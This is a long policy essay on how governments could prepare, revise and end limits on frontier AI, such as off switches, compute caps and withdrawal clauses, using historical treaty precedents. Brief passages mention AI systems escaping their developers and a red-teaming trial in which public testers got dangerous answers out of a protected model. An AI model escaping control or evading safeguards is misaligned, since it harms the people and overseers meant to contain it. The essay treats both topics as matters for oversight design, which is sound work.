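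A step that helps under every end-state will also help people pursuing an end-state one opposes. Barnett and Scher consider it reckless for the US government to race to superintelligence through a national project. They admit that research into who has which AI abilities would help both a halt and such a project. A government could likewise use a chip registry to identify which chips to take over for its own race.

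In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues use a longer version of the test. They aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides, so they look for preparations that would be worthwhile either way. Each must be cheap or clearly useful even if the feared risks prove unlikely, and must not slow the spread of existing AI. It should also target only activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm, avoid putting careful companies and countries at a disadvantage, and avoid creating a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

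They recommend, among other things, that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing body, place staff inside frontier companies. They want Congress to give the center at least $84 million a year. That is a small sum to guard against a serious danger, and the staff would learn useful things about AI even if the danger never came.

Their list also includes tighter American controls on chips and chipmaking machines. These might gain the United States time and bargaining power, but China would see them very differently. American export controls already give China a reason to hide its chips, and tighter ones would make a shared registry harder to negotiate. A rival may resent a step that the country taking it won't regret, so planners who need the rival's agreement should also apply the test from the rival's side.

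### What an option is worth

Suppose a preparatory step costs 1. There is a 30 percent chance that a government will later need to limit AI, and in that case the step will save it 10. The step is worth

0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2

Now suppose there is also a 20 percent chance that someone misuses the machinery, for example by shutting down a political opponent's company, at a cost of 5. The step is then worth

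0.3 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 − 1 = 1

It is still worth taking, but by a smaller margin. If the other estimates stay the same, any one of these changes would reverse the verdict:

| Estimate | In the example | The step is no longer worth taking if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a limit is needed | 30% | Below 20% |
| Saving if it is needed | 10 | Below about 6.7 |
| Chance of misuse | 20% | Above 40% |
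| Cost of misuse | 5 | Above 10 |
| Cost of the step | 1 | Above 2 |

The verdict is most sensitive to the first two rows, where an error of a third is enough to reverse it. People also disagree most about the first row, the chance of needing a limit. Someone who puts that chance at 80 percent would value the step at 6, and someone who puts it at 25 percent would value it at 0.5, so both can support the step without settling who is right. But someone who puts the chance at 5 percent would value the step at −1.5 and should oppose it.

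Extreme outcomes can outweigh everything else in this calculation. If misuse could help a government make itself a permanent dictatorship, a harm of 100, a 2 percent chance of it would cancel the step's whole value. If the step could help prevent a catastrophe with a harm of 100, a 2 percent chance of needing the step would be enough to break even under the original misuse figures. Nobody can measure a 2 percent chance of either event, so people with different fears can do the same calculation in good faith and reach opposite answers.

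The example also assumes that a government that doesn't prepare now can't do so later. Suppose it waits and builds the machinery only if a limit becomes necessary, with a chance *r* of finishing in time. It would pay the cost and run the risk of misuse only in that case, so waiting is worth

0.3 × (10*r* − 1 − 1)

This is more than 1, the value of acting now, if *r* is above about 53 percent. So the case for acting early depends on how long the preparations take as well as how likely the danger is.

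AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that the US government could already require American companies to slow down with essentially no further preparation, though preparing would make this cheaper and more effective. Verification between rival countries would take much longer to build. Fist and colleagues say that no technology for verifying how others use their AI chips is mature, and that by some optimistic counts barely 50 people in the world work on it. If these estimates are right, a government with limited money should fund international verification first.

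### An off switch before a decision to halt

Barnett and Scher make the best-known case for preparing a halt before deciding whether to carry it out. They accept that there isn't enough political will for a halt today, so they mainly ask governments to preserve the option by building an off switch, which would not commit anyone to using it.

The switch would need several levels. At the lowest, governments could find and shut down a single AI system that had escaped its developer. At the next, they could stop dangerous development for months or a few years while they worked out something more durable. At the highest, they could maintain a moratorium for decades. Barnett and Scher suggest that the first useful version might work only inside the United States. In the summer of 2026, bipartisan US legislation raised the possibility of the government shutting down dangerous AI systems, according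 to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*.

Barnett and Scher leave open who would control an international switch, mentioning the US government, the UN Security Council and a coalition of countries. The Security Council has the broadest legal authority of the three, but a single veto could block a halt. Whoever controlled the switch would also need to act in time without reacting to every false alarm, since an unnecessary shutdown could be very expensive.

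They admit that someone could abuse the switch for authoritarian ends, and they rate the danger of lasting harmful rule under their plan as medium. To reduce this danger, they propose that many countries enforce the halt under rules that apply equally to all. This lowers the chance of abuse, but it also lets more governments block a halt that the world needs.

The earlier example can show the trade-off. Suppose a government that controlled the switch alone would use it in 80 percent of the cases where a halt was necessary, and would misuse it with a probability of 20 percent. The switch would be worth

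0.3 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 − 1 = 0.4

If two such governments had to agree and judged independently, they would use the switch in 64 percent of the necessary cases and have a 4 percent chance of misusing it. The switch would then be worth about 0.7. The second key helps here because misuse is harmful. If the harm from misuse were only 2, a single key would be slightly better. In practice, two friendly governments might share temptations, so the second key would add less protection than in this calculation.

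Readers raised other objections when MIRI posted a summary of the plan. One doubted that a long pause could last, because a single country might break it and others would struggle to check whether it had. The reply was that this depends on how many countries could do dangerous work, how long it would take them and how visible it would be. If the world got rid of its advanced AI chips, for example, a violation would be slow and easy to detect. That answers the objection in principle, but few governments would agree to give up their advanced chips today.

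Another reader thought most governments fear a rival with advanced AI more than they fear AI that escapes control. Barnett and Scher ask whether concentrating AI development in the United States would make a halt easier. If this reader is right, other countries might see that concentration as a threat, and it could make war more likely. Building an off switch therefore favors some end-states over others, even if nobody ever uses it, because governments have to decide where the chips are and who has access to them.

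Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, reach a similar conclusion from a more hopeful starting point. They assume the benefits of very powerful AI will probably outweigh the risks, and that governments need a long time to learn how to regulate well. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now but build the capacity for it. The first measures would include reports from AI companies, protection for whistleblowers, staff who can test new models, and legal definitions that officials can update quickly. Bullock (2026) contrasts this approach with leaving AI largely to existing laws and voluntary standards, and with holding back frontier models until developers can prove them safe.

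Winter and Bullock say that their measures would impose only negligible burdens on companies and that taxpayers would bear the cost. That makes their plan easier to accept than an off switch, which requires governments to be able to close data centres against their owners' wishes. Both plans involve gathering information about frontier AI, so their supporters could start with that. They would probably disagree once someone proposed giving an agency the power to stop a company.

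### The Scramble

A 2026 essay, *The Scramble*, focuses on what a government would need in the first weeks of an emergency. It describes a US president who suddenly becomes alarmed about superintelligence and summons AI executives and security advisers to the White House. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took three years to negotiate and two more to take effect. According to the essay, an AI emergency is likely to be more like the Cuban missile crisis, which lasted 13 days and in which about 15 people made the main decisions.

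Its author sketches the following sequence:

| Stage | Length | What would happen |
|---|---|---|
| The scramble | 2 to 4 weeks | The government decides to act and seeks a first deal |
| Interim deal | About 3 months | The largest data centres face strict limits, which governments check with spies, satellites and inspectors |
| Durable deal | Open | More countries join and better verification tools come into use |
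| Safe superintelligence | Open | Developers build it if people want it and know how to do so safely |

In the second stage, American companies would sign a charter saying what they won't do and how they will check on each other. The United States would also need a deal with China, but might have time to start alone. The author guesses that China would need 10 to 14 months to reach the point where American companies had stopped.

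The essay's most useful advice is to leave elaborate verification tools, such as cryptographic proof of how a company trained its model, until governments have gained some time. Fewer than 100 people work full time on verifying frontier AI, but the author wouldn't be surprised if an emergency multiplied that number by 100 to 1,000, so these tools could be built later. Governments would have to begin with methods they already trusted. For instance, an inspector could look for the high-speed cabling that large training runs need without learning much about the owner's models.

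This follows the same logic as the value of waiting. If many newly funded experts could probably finish a task in time after the crisis began, there is little reason to start it now. There is more reason to start early on work that a president would need on the first day, because it probably wouldn't be ready otherwise. The author's examples are a map of existing monitoring methods and a briefing memo for the emergency meeting. The author also suggests prizes for tools that are nearly ready to use.

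But money can't speed up everything. A new verification method may need months of trials before a rival will trust it, and hiring more engineers can't shorten a trial that must run for a year. A three-month deal might then expire before its replacement is ready. Some of the slower research probably has to begin before the emergency, even if most of the limited budget goes to simpler tools.

The plan also depends on the companies stopping at the right moment, shortly before AI systems could improve themselves without constraint. It doesn't include a pause today, because there is no political will for one and because AI has so far been beneficial and taught researchers a good deal. There is no agreed test for when to stop, and a president might become alarmed only after the right moment had passed. An earlier pause would be harder to win politically, but its timing would matter less. For anyone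 relying on the later pause, agreeing on a test is therefore another task for the period before the scramble.

### Base camps for nuclear abolition

The former US secretaries of state George Shultz and Henry Kissinger, former defence secretary William Perry and former senator Sam Nunn faced a similar problem when they called for a world without nuclear weapons in January 2007. A year later, they compared this goal to the top of a very tall mountain that the world could not yet see. They argued that governments should climb to higher ground, where the top would be more visible.

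Perry and others developed this into the idea of a base camp. Climbers stop there because it is safer than the slope below, and they can stay if the weather turns. A nuclear base camp would be a set of conditions that made the world safer and governments could maintain even if relations worsened. They could then decide whether they could reach the summit, a world without nuclear weapons. The steps towards the base camp included smaller arsenals, longer warning times, better security for nuclear material, and an end to nuclear tests and the production of bomb material.

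People who rejected the goal of abolishing nuclear weapons could still help with interim steps towards it. In 2009 Perry chaired a commission on American nuclear policy whose vice-chairman, the former defence secretary James Schlesinger, thought abolition was a fantasy. The commission still agreed on nearly everything in its report. The main exception was whether the United States should ratify the treaty banning all nuclear tests. Its members all wanted to reduce nuclear dangers in the near term, and that was enough for them to agree on most of the steps.

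The world hasn't completed the interim steps toward abolishing nuclear weapons. Neither the test ban nor a ban on making material for bombs is in force, and nothing has replaced New START. So there is no evidence from this case that a distant goal becomes easier to reach once interim steps are complete. Some of the steps still did lasting good. During a series of nuclear security summits between 2010 and 2016, more than a dozen countries got rid of all their highly enriched uranium, which terrorists might have used in a bomb. Those countries are safer without it, even if nuclear weapons are never abolished.

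### The Oslo Accords

Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) also took interim steps without agreeing on a final goal, with much worse results. In September 1993 they signed the first of the Oslo Accords. The PLO had just recognised Israel's right to exist, and Israel had recognised the PLO as the representative of the Palestinian people. Under the accord, Palestinians would govern themselves in parts of the West Bank and Gaza for up to five years. By the third year, the two sides would start negotiating the hardest questions, including borders, Jerusalem, Israeli settlements and the fate of Palestinian refugees.

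Some early steps went ahead. Israeli forces left most of Gaza and the town of Jericho in 1994, and a new Palestinian Authority took over there. A second agreement in 1995 divided the West Bank into three kinds of area with different degrees of Palestinian control and committed Israel to further withdrawals. Talks on the final questions formally opened in May 1996 but soon stalled. The interim period ended in May 1999 without a settlement. A summit at Camp David failed in July 2000, and a Palestinian uprising that began that September led to years of killing on both sides.

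Historians and former negotiators still disagree about why the process failed, but many blame its design. Because the accords left the final outcome open, each side had reason to improve its position before the final talks and to hold back concessions it might need then. The accords said that interim arrangements should not prejudge the outcome, but they did not explicitly freeze settlements. The number of Israeli settlers in the West Bank, which Palestinians hoped to govern, rose from about 110,000 in 1993 to more than 190,000 in 2000, not counting East Jerusalem.

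Others think the design could have worked if the parties had kept their promises. Israelis point to suicide bombings and to the Palestinian Authority's failure to disarm the groups responsible. Palestinians point to late withdrawals and to Israeli closures that cut them off from jobs and each other. Each side treated the other's breaches as a reason for its own, and the accords gave no neutral body the power to decide who was at fault.

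Violent opponents of the accords also had years to wreck them. In February 1994, an Israeli settler murdered 29 Palestinians at prayer in Hebron. In November 1995, an Israeli extremist killed Yitzhak Rabin, the prime minister who had signed the first agreement. Bombings by Palestinian militants early in 1996 killed dozens of people, and that May Israeli voters narrowly elected Benjamin Netanyahu, who had opposed the accords. On this account, a shorter process might have survived, because its opponents would have had less time to derail it.

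A bleaker explanation is that there was no final settlement both sides would have accepted. A month before his death, Rabin told the Israeli parliament that he wanted a Palestinian entity that was less than a state, with Jerusalem united under Israeli rule. The PLO wanted a full state with its capital in East Jerusalem. Edward Said, the Palestinian-American scholar, argued in 1993 that the far weaker Palestinian side had surrendered too much and would not recover it later. Dennis Ross, the chief American negotiator, put most of the blame for the failure in 2000 on the PLO's leader, Yasser Arafat. Robert Malley, who was also on the American team at Camp David, thought Israeli and American mistakes mattered too, and that years of broken interim promises had left Arafat deeply suspicious.

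These accounts overlap, and no one can know what would have happened if Rabin had lived or the settlements had been frozen. The failure at Camp David suggests that the gap between the two sides' positions was wide, but they had also spent seven years losing trust in each other. It is also unclear whether they should have settled everything at the start. They put off the final questions in 1993 because they could not agree on them, so insisting on an answer might have meant no accords.

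The two precedents differ most in what happened during the wait for further steps. A country that gave up its highly enriched uranium was better off even if nobody took another step, and giving it up didn't make abolition any harder. Under Oslo, many people on both sides found the interim arrangement hard to live with, and the growth of settlements made one of the possible end-states steadily harder to reach. Planners should therefore add to their test the question of who will have gained from the delay if the next step never comes.

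Under a chip registry with no limits attached, companies could go on training larger models while governments talked, so the world would move by default towards the end-state with few limits. Some of that movement would be permanent, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded its weights. Barnett and Scher ask how far dangerous AI could spread before an off switch stopped being feasible.

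Governments that can't yet agree on a halt could, alongside the registry, ban publishing the weights of models above a set capability threshold while they negotiate. The ban would expire on a fixed date unless they renewed it. Developers of open models would bear most of the burden, and some would reasonably object that the largest closed companies were giving up nothing. But the ban would be narrow and easy to lift, whereas published weights can't be recalled.

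## Revising, relaxing and ending the limits

Negotiators set a limit using what they know at the time. Later research may show that the limit is too loose, too strict or no longer necessary, so an agreement meant to last for decades needs a way to change it. The agreement also needs a rule for what happens when the parties can't agree, because that rule determines who can block a change.

### How the Montreal Protocol tightened

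Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, governments agreed to study the problem but did not restrict any chemicals. In the Montreal Protocol two years later, industrialised countries agreed to freeze their use of CFCs at the 1986 level from mid-1989, then reduce it to 80 percent of that level from mid-1993 and 50 percent from mid-1998. They aimed to eliminate the chemicals eventually but set no date.

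Starting in 1990, governments had to reassess the limits at least every four years, using reports from expert panels. The panels reported in 1989 that CFCs were causing the ozone hole over Antarctica and that the agreed cuts wouldn't be enough to repair it. In London in June 1990, the parties agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000. They also scheduled a review for 1992 "with the objective of accelerating the reduction schedule", according to the text in a Marine Mammal Commission compendium. By 1992, scientists had found that the ozone layer was also thinning over heavily populated regions in spring and summer, and engineers thought industry could replace nearly all CFCs by the mid-1990s. In Copenhagen in November 1992, the parties brought the phase-out forward to 1996.

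| For industrialised countries | Agreed in 1987 | Agreed in 1990 | Agreed in 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut to half the 1986 level or less | 50% from mid-1998 | 50% from 1995 | 25% from 1994 |
| Full phase-out | No date | 1 January 2000 | 1 January 1996 |
| CFCs a country could use from 1995 to 2004 | 6.05 years' worth | 1.45 years' worth | 0.25 years' worth |

The last row measures use in years of consumption at the 1986 rate. It leaves out exemptions, such as the CFCs the parties later allowed for asthma inhalers. It also leaves out developing countries, which had until 2010 under the current text of *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987).

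The parties could move this fast because of an unusual rule. A treaty change normally binds only the governments that ratify it, which can take years. Under the Montreal Protocol, the parties could tighten limits on chemicals it already covered by making an "adjustment", which bound every party six months after the UN notified them. They had to seek consensus first, but could decide by a two-thirds majority if that failed. The United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996) records that the parties adopted adjustments on 7 December 1995 and that most of the changes bound every party from 5 August 1996. Adding a new chemical still required ratification. At the London meeting the parties did both, and the adjustments took effect in March 1991, 17 months before the amendment that added new chemicals.

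The drafters also made it hard to weaken the limits. According to Lawreader's copy of the 1987 text, the cut to 50 percent would apply unless two-thirds of the parties voting, representing at least two-thirds of consumption, decided otherwise in light of the experts' assessments. A government couldn't stop the cut by refusing to agree to it.

An AI agreement could use a similar rule to keep a compute cap from loosening as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues would let members change the cap after their treaty takes effect, under an executive council that starts with only the United States and China. The two can move quickly if they agree, but either can block a change. A six-month delay would also do more harm than it did for CFCs. In six months, the effective cap grows by a factor of about 1.7 if training efficiency triples each year, and by about 2.4 if it grows sixfold each year.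 Members could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance to lower the cap whenever measured efficiency rises by a set amount.

### The Paris Agreement's five-year cycle

In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments set a common goal of keeping global warming well below 2°C and trying to limit it to 1.5°C, but let each state choose its own contribution. States submit new pledges every five years, and each pledge must go further than the last, as Business Standard's *Current climate pledges will cut emissions by just 6% by 2035* (2026) explains. Governments also review their collective progress in a global stocktake, which they first completed in 2023 and will repeat in 2028. If the stocktake shows the pledges are too weak, nobody can vote to strengthen them.

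The latest climate pledges fall well short of the cuts needed. According to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), the UN Environment Programme found in October that if every country fully carried out its pledge, emissions in 2035 would be 11 to 15 percent below their 2025 level. They would need to fall by 45 percent even if warming were allowed to peak at about 1.7 to 1.8°C before returning to 1.5°C by 2100. In a separate review of pledges, the UN expected a cut of only 6 percent from the 2019 level, or 9 percent if countries also met targets that depend on conditions such as foreign aid, according to The Straits Times' *World’s climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what’s needed* (2026). The two reviews use different starting years, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

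Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) tests the cycle more directly by comparing the outlook before and after the latest round of pledges. If governments met all their targets for 2030 and 2035, warming would reach 2.6°C in 2100, the same as in the previous estimate. Each new pledge is supposed to improve on the last, but this entire round did not lower projected warming.

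The agreement's defenders can point to longer-term progress. According to a draft decision in UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), some projections before Paris had put warming above 4°C. Some of the improvement since then probably came from cheaper solar and wind power, which would have spread without the agreement, though perhaps more slowly. Governments never adopted the draft, and their November conference in Antalya ended without an overall decision. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, report that governments also failed to agree on guidance for what national pledges should contain.

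Progress can also look better when a large country leaves an agreement. The gap between countries' climate pledges and their policies seemed to shrink in 2026 mostly because analysts stopped counting the American pledge after the United States withdrew, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). A similar measure for AI would need to keep counting the chips of any country that left.

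The Montreal Protocol had a better revision rule, but it also addressed an easier problem. A few companies made most CFCs and could develop substitutes, whereas almost every business uses fossil fuels. Frontier AI also comes from a few companies, but governments expect far more wealth and military power from it than they did from CFCs, so they might resist binding revisions.

### How treaties end

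In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a July 2026 workshop paper, Lennart Finke considers when governments should relax or end a limit on AI. He assumes that NATO members and China have agreed on a compute cap, while a few less capable countries remain outside the agreement. By his definition, raising the cap relaxes the agreement, and a large enough increase would amount to ending it.

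He surveys agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and finds none with specific criteria for voiding the whole treaty. Some have an expiry date, as START did, but the agreements mostly set out how one state can leave before the goal is reached. Under several arms treaties, a state can withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. It must explain its decision and give notice, usually of three to twelve months.

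Each state judges its own reasons for withdrawing, so a withdrawal clause can let a government leave simply because it wants to. In December 2001, the United States gave six months' notice that it would withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, citing possible missile attacks by terrorists or hostile states. The treaty banned the defences that President George W. Bush wanted against such attacks.

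North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty was more disputed. It gave the required three months' notice in March 1993, then suspended it with one day left. In January 2003 it announced that it would leave the next day, claiming that only one day of its notice remained. Many governments still don't recognise the withdrawal. An AI agreement could prevent a similar dispute by requiring a state that suspends its notice to restart the full notice period.

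Leaving out a withdrawal clause wouldn't necessarily keep every country in the treaty. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the parties can end a treaty if they all agree, and one party can seek to leave after a fundamental change of circumstances that nobody foresaw. Finke thinks this might apply if an outside country gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members had. But negotiators who had discussed that possibility could hardly claim they hadn't foreseen it, so a government worried about outsiders would be wise to insist on an explicit withdrawal clause.

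### What should allow the cap to rise

Finke judges possible relaxation conditions by four criteria. *Accuracy* is how well the condition shows whether AI development has become safe enough, even if companies try to satisfy it only on paper. *Preservation of sovereignty* is how much freedom it leaves governments to act on their own assessment. *Verifiability* is how clearly everyone can tell that it has been met, and *precedent* is its record in earlier treaties.

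He suggests ranking them in that order:

accuracy > preservation of sovereignty > verifiability > precedent

The ranking assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s and expect large economic benefits from it. Such governments would care most about relaxing the cap safely, because raising it too early or delaying needlessly would be very harmful. Finke thinks less fearful governments would give more weight to the other three tests.

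Verifiability may deserve higher priority. If the United States thinks a condition for lifting the cap has been met and China doesn't, the United States may start a large training run that China considers a breach. Keeping the cap until both agree reduces that risk, although the more impatient government might then leave the agreement.

His grades for the main candidates are:

| Condition for relaxing or leaving | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
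|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A global AI development project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that a later body will set | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

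These are one researcher's judgements, and Finke's table doesn't entirely match his text, which calls the precedent for having no condition low. The table still shows the main difficulty, which is that nobody knows exactly how to define the only condition he rates high for accuracy. That condition is progress in preparedness, his term for safety research and society's ability to cope with advanced AI.

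Governments could judge preparedness by asking a council of experts how likely AI is to cause human extinction over, say, 25 years, with and without the cap, and remove the cap once it no longer made much difference. (Finke's sentence reverses the comparison, which would end the agreement when it was doing the most good.) But the council might care mainly about extinction while a government cared more about unemployment, and the government might resent having to follow the council's advice. The council could instead judge whether a list of specific problems had been solved, much as mathematicians judge solutions to the Millennium Prize Problems.

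Finke also describes several technical tests. Developers might have to prove mathematically that a system can't produce certain harmful outputs, or explain its outputs completely in terms of concepts that people can understand. Many developers think such proofs aren't feasible. A more practical test is to pay people to try to get dangerous answers from a model. In one trial that Finke cites, testers spent about 3,000 hours attacking a protected system, and none got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developer opened a challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. If limits were relaxed on the basis of such a test, the rules would have to specify who attacks the system, for how long and for what reward, because a company could otherwise pass by hiring weak testers.

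Waiting for a period without AI-related incidents is easier, but it reveals little about systems more capable than those in use. Someone who wanted to keep the cap could also deliberately cause an incident. Creating a single global AI project would reduce the pressure to race, but any country whose participation was required could keep the cap in place by staying out.

### Five years, then a new body

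Finke's own recommendation postpones the choice. The cap would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The members would have to approve these conditions. If they couldn't agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

He takes the idea from the Vienna Convention of 1985, under which governments researched the ozone problem before agreeing on limits. He reverses the order for AI because it is advancing so quickly. The limits would start at once, and the research would determine when to relax them.

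This mostly leaves a later body to decide the still unknown end-state, but there are good reasons for that. Governments could accept a temporary cap without first agreeing on what safe AI looks like. In five years, researchers would probably know more about which safety methods work, and the organisation would have had time to turn that knowledge into tests. The gates that AI companies are proposing for themselves could give the organisation a starting point.

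More research can't settle a disagreement about goals, though. When governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, they already wanted to eliminate CFCs eventually, so the experts only had to help them decide how soon. Someone who wants a permanent ban on superintelligence and someone who wants to build it carefully could accept the same evidence and still disagree about whether to raise the cap.

Finke suggests surveying American and Chinese AI experts about the risks and the most promising ways to address them. The survey could begin before any treaty exists, though he expects contradictory answers at first. If the experts disagreed mainly about evidence, a later body would have a reasonable chance of resolving the dispute. If they disagreed about whether anyone should ever build superintelligence, governments would know that five more years of research might not help.

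The rule for a deadlock may matter more than the new organisation. Finke doesn't say what happens if some members want an extension and others don't, but an agreement with a fixed term would presumably expire. Suppose two governments each have an 80 percent chance of wanting to keep the cap after five years, and decide independently. If both must vote to renew it, the chance that it survives is

0.8 × 0.8 = 64%

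If it continues unless both vote to end it, the chance is

1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 96%

Although the governments want the same things in both cases, the one that likes the cap least decides under an expiry rule, while the one that likes it most decides under a continuation rule. A government might refuse to join a cap that its rival could prolong indefinitely, which is a serious argument for Finke's fixed term. A withdrawal clause would reduce the worry about being locked in, but the 96 percent figure would then be too optimistic, because an unhappy government could leave.

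### Four months' notice

To decide how much notice a departing member should give, Finke imagines an outside country that has acquired enough chips to train a model at the cap and is starting to build a data centre for them. The members would need to be free of the cap soon enough to stay ahead of that country. He assumes the cap is about what one American data centre contributes to a current frontier training run. The fastest planned build of a gigawatt-scale data centre takes 12 months, but the fastest completed build of any frontier data centre took about four months. He therefore recommends four months' notice, which is shorter than the notice period in most of the 86 international agreements in a study he cites.

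The calculation assumes that members notice the construction as soon as it begins. If they noticed it two months late, the outsider's data centre would open two months before they were free to exceed the cap. The members would still have their existing chips, and the outsider would still have to train its model, so the delay might not be decisive.

The result also depends heavily on the level of the cap. At the 10²⁴ FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose, about 770 H100s running at half speed could reach the limit in a month. An outsider could put that many chips in an existing data centre, so members would get little or no warning from construction. Finke accepts that a smaller facility would take less time to build. He also notes that his reasoning would change if members could monitor or prevent outsiders' purchases of computing power.

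A longer notice period would also give the remaining members time to respond before the departing country began a large training run. The United States and China would each want that time if the other decided to leave. Members could set a short notice period for withdrawals prompted by outside threats and a longer one for all others. An independent body would have to confirm the outside threat, or a government could invent one to leave sooner. Finke wouldn't include a withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

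### Preparing for the last day

AI companies that know when a compute cap will expire could stockpile chips and plan a huge training run to start as soon as it ends. If the cap had been 10²⁴ FLOP, a company with 100,000 H100s could exceed it a hundredfold within a month, before governments had studied any models trained with amounts of compute in between.

Companies expected the Montreal Protocol's limits on CFCs to tighten, so they had a reason to invest in substitutes. If AI companies instead expect a cap to disappear, they have a reason to invest in exceeding it.

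Finke recognises this problem and says the agreement might need further limits to deal with it, which would be harder to enforce. The chip controls in the treaty by Scher and colleagues would help because inspectors could see large stocks of chips building up, but those chips also have lawful uses. Inspectors also could not stop a company from planning in private.

Making expiry less likely would weaken the incentive. Suppose preparing costs a company 2 and brings it 10 if the cap ends. With the 36 percent chance of expiry in the earlier example, preparing is worth

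0.36 × 10 − 2 = 1.6

With a 4 percent chance, preparing is worth −1.6, so the company would do better to wait. It would again have an incentive to prepare if most of the chips were useful anyway, because preparing would then cost very little.

Members could also end the cap gradually. If they hadn't agreed on relaxation conditions after five years, the cap could triple every six months instead of disappearing. Starting from 10²⁴ FLOP, it would pass 10²⁶ with the fifth increase, two years after the first. Evaluators could study each generation of models before companies trained the next, and members could stop the increases if they found a serious danger. The chips would have to stay in monitored facilities throughout those two years, so the inspections would need to expire later than the original cap.

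## When interim steps delay or replace the goal

An interim step can work as its drafters intended and still make the final goal harder to reach. Rivals may put their effort into whatever the step leaves unrestricted. The public may lose interest once the most visible harm has stopped. Voters offered a mild measure may stop supporting a stronger one. Critics of gradual AI rules worry about all three effects, and there is some evidence for each.

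### From battleships to cruisers

In February 1922, Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty to end a race in capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. Britain and the United States could each keep 525,000 tons of them, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. With a few exceptions, none of the five could start building a new capital ship for ten years.

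The treaty limited cruisers, which are smaller, to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns, but it did not limit their number. Naval designers soon treated the maximum as the standard, and the navies began competing in cruisers instead. Britain, the United States and Japan tried to cap them at Geneva in 1927 and failed. In London in 1930 they agreed to limit the heaviest type to 18 ships for the United States, 15 for Britain and 12 for Japan.

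The navies still built much less than they had given up. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, had opened the Washington conference by proposing that the three largest navies scrap 66 capital ships, built or planned, totaling about 1.88 million tons. The final treaty stayed close to his plan. The 45 heavy cruisers allowed in 1930 came to about 435,000 tons, so even if the treaty caused every one of them, the navies replaced less than a quarter of the lost tonnage. This comparison overstates the treaty's effect in one way, because many of the scrapped ships were old, and understates it in another, because a cruiser was much weaker than a battleship.

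Aircraft carriers are a more worrying example. The treaty capped them too, but it let the United States and Japan turn some unfinished capital ships into carriers. Two of Japan's conversions, *Akagi* and *Kaga*, took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, when carriers were becoming more important than battleships. A cap does the most harm when it pushes effort towards the technology that will matter next, and negotiators may not know which technology that is.

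### More warheads on the same launchers

In May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union concluded the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). They agreed to freeze their numbers of missile launchers for five years, but not the number of warheads on each missile. American engineers were already fitting missiles with several warheads that could hit separate targets. By the late 1970s the American force looked roughly like this:

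| American missiles | Launchers | Separate targets each could hit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III (land) | 550 | 3 | 1,650 |
| Poseidon (submarine) | 496 | About 10 | 4,960 |
| All others | 664 | 1 | 664 |
| Total | 1,710 | | 7,274 |

The United States could therefore aim at more than four times as many targets as it had launchers. The Soviet Union followed from the mid-1970s, and a decade later 818 of its land-based missiles could carry a total of about 5,800 warheads.

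SALT I probably didn't cause most of this. The United States first tested these warheads in 1968 and deployed them in 1970, two years before the agreement. The freeze on launchers gave military planners another reason to want more warheads per missile, but nobody can say how much difference it made. Henry Kissinger, who helped negotiate the freeze, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about the consequences of multiple warheads. START did limit warheads, but it came 19 years after SALT I.

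Planners may be better off without a cap if it drives a rival to build something worse. But if the rival would have built it anyway, the cap is just incomplete, and the solution is to extend it.

### What a compute cap would displace

In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about MIRI's work on a treaty, Scher (2025) said that AI progress comes from both chips and algorithms. He warned that if governments banned advances in only one, the other would continue, often in ways that are hard to predict.

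Companies that couldn't spend money on larger training runs could spend it on research, which would speed up the drift that already loosens a fixed cap. Suppose the computation in the largest runs grows fourfold a year, and better methods make each operation worth three times as much. Effective compute then grows twelvefold a year. A cap stops the fourfold part. If the diverted money raises the gain from better methods from threefold to sixfold, the results are:

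| | Growth after 1 year | Growth after 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 12-fold | 1,728-fold |
| Cap, with money diverted to research | 6-fold | 216-fold |
| Cap, with no diversion | 3-fold | 27-fold |

Diversion greatly weakens the cap here, but the cap still helps. The extra research would cancel the cap's benefit only if it raised the yearly gain from better methods to twelvefold. That seems unlikely if people do the research, though perhaps less so if AI systems do most of it.

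Companies could also run more copies of their existing models or let them reason for longer. Scher suggested in August 2025 that a treaty could permit this, because as far as he knew nobody had trained a dangerous model yet. If someone had, he said, governments would need to draw the line elsewhere. OpenAI's Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra a year later suggests that governments might need to do so, because a training cap does nothing about a dangerous model that a company has already trained.

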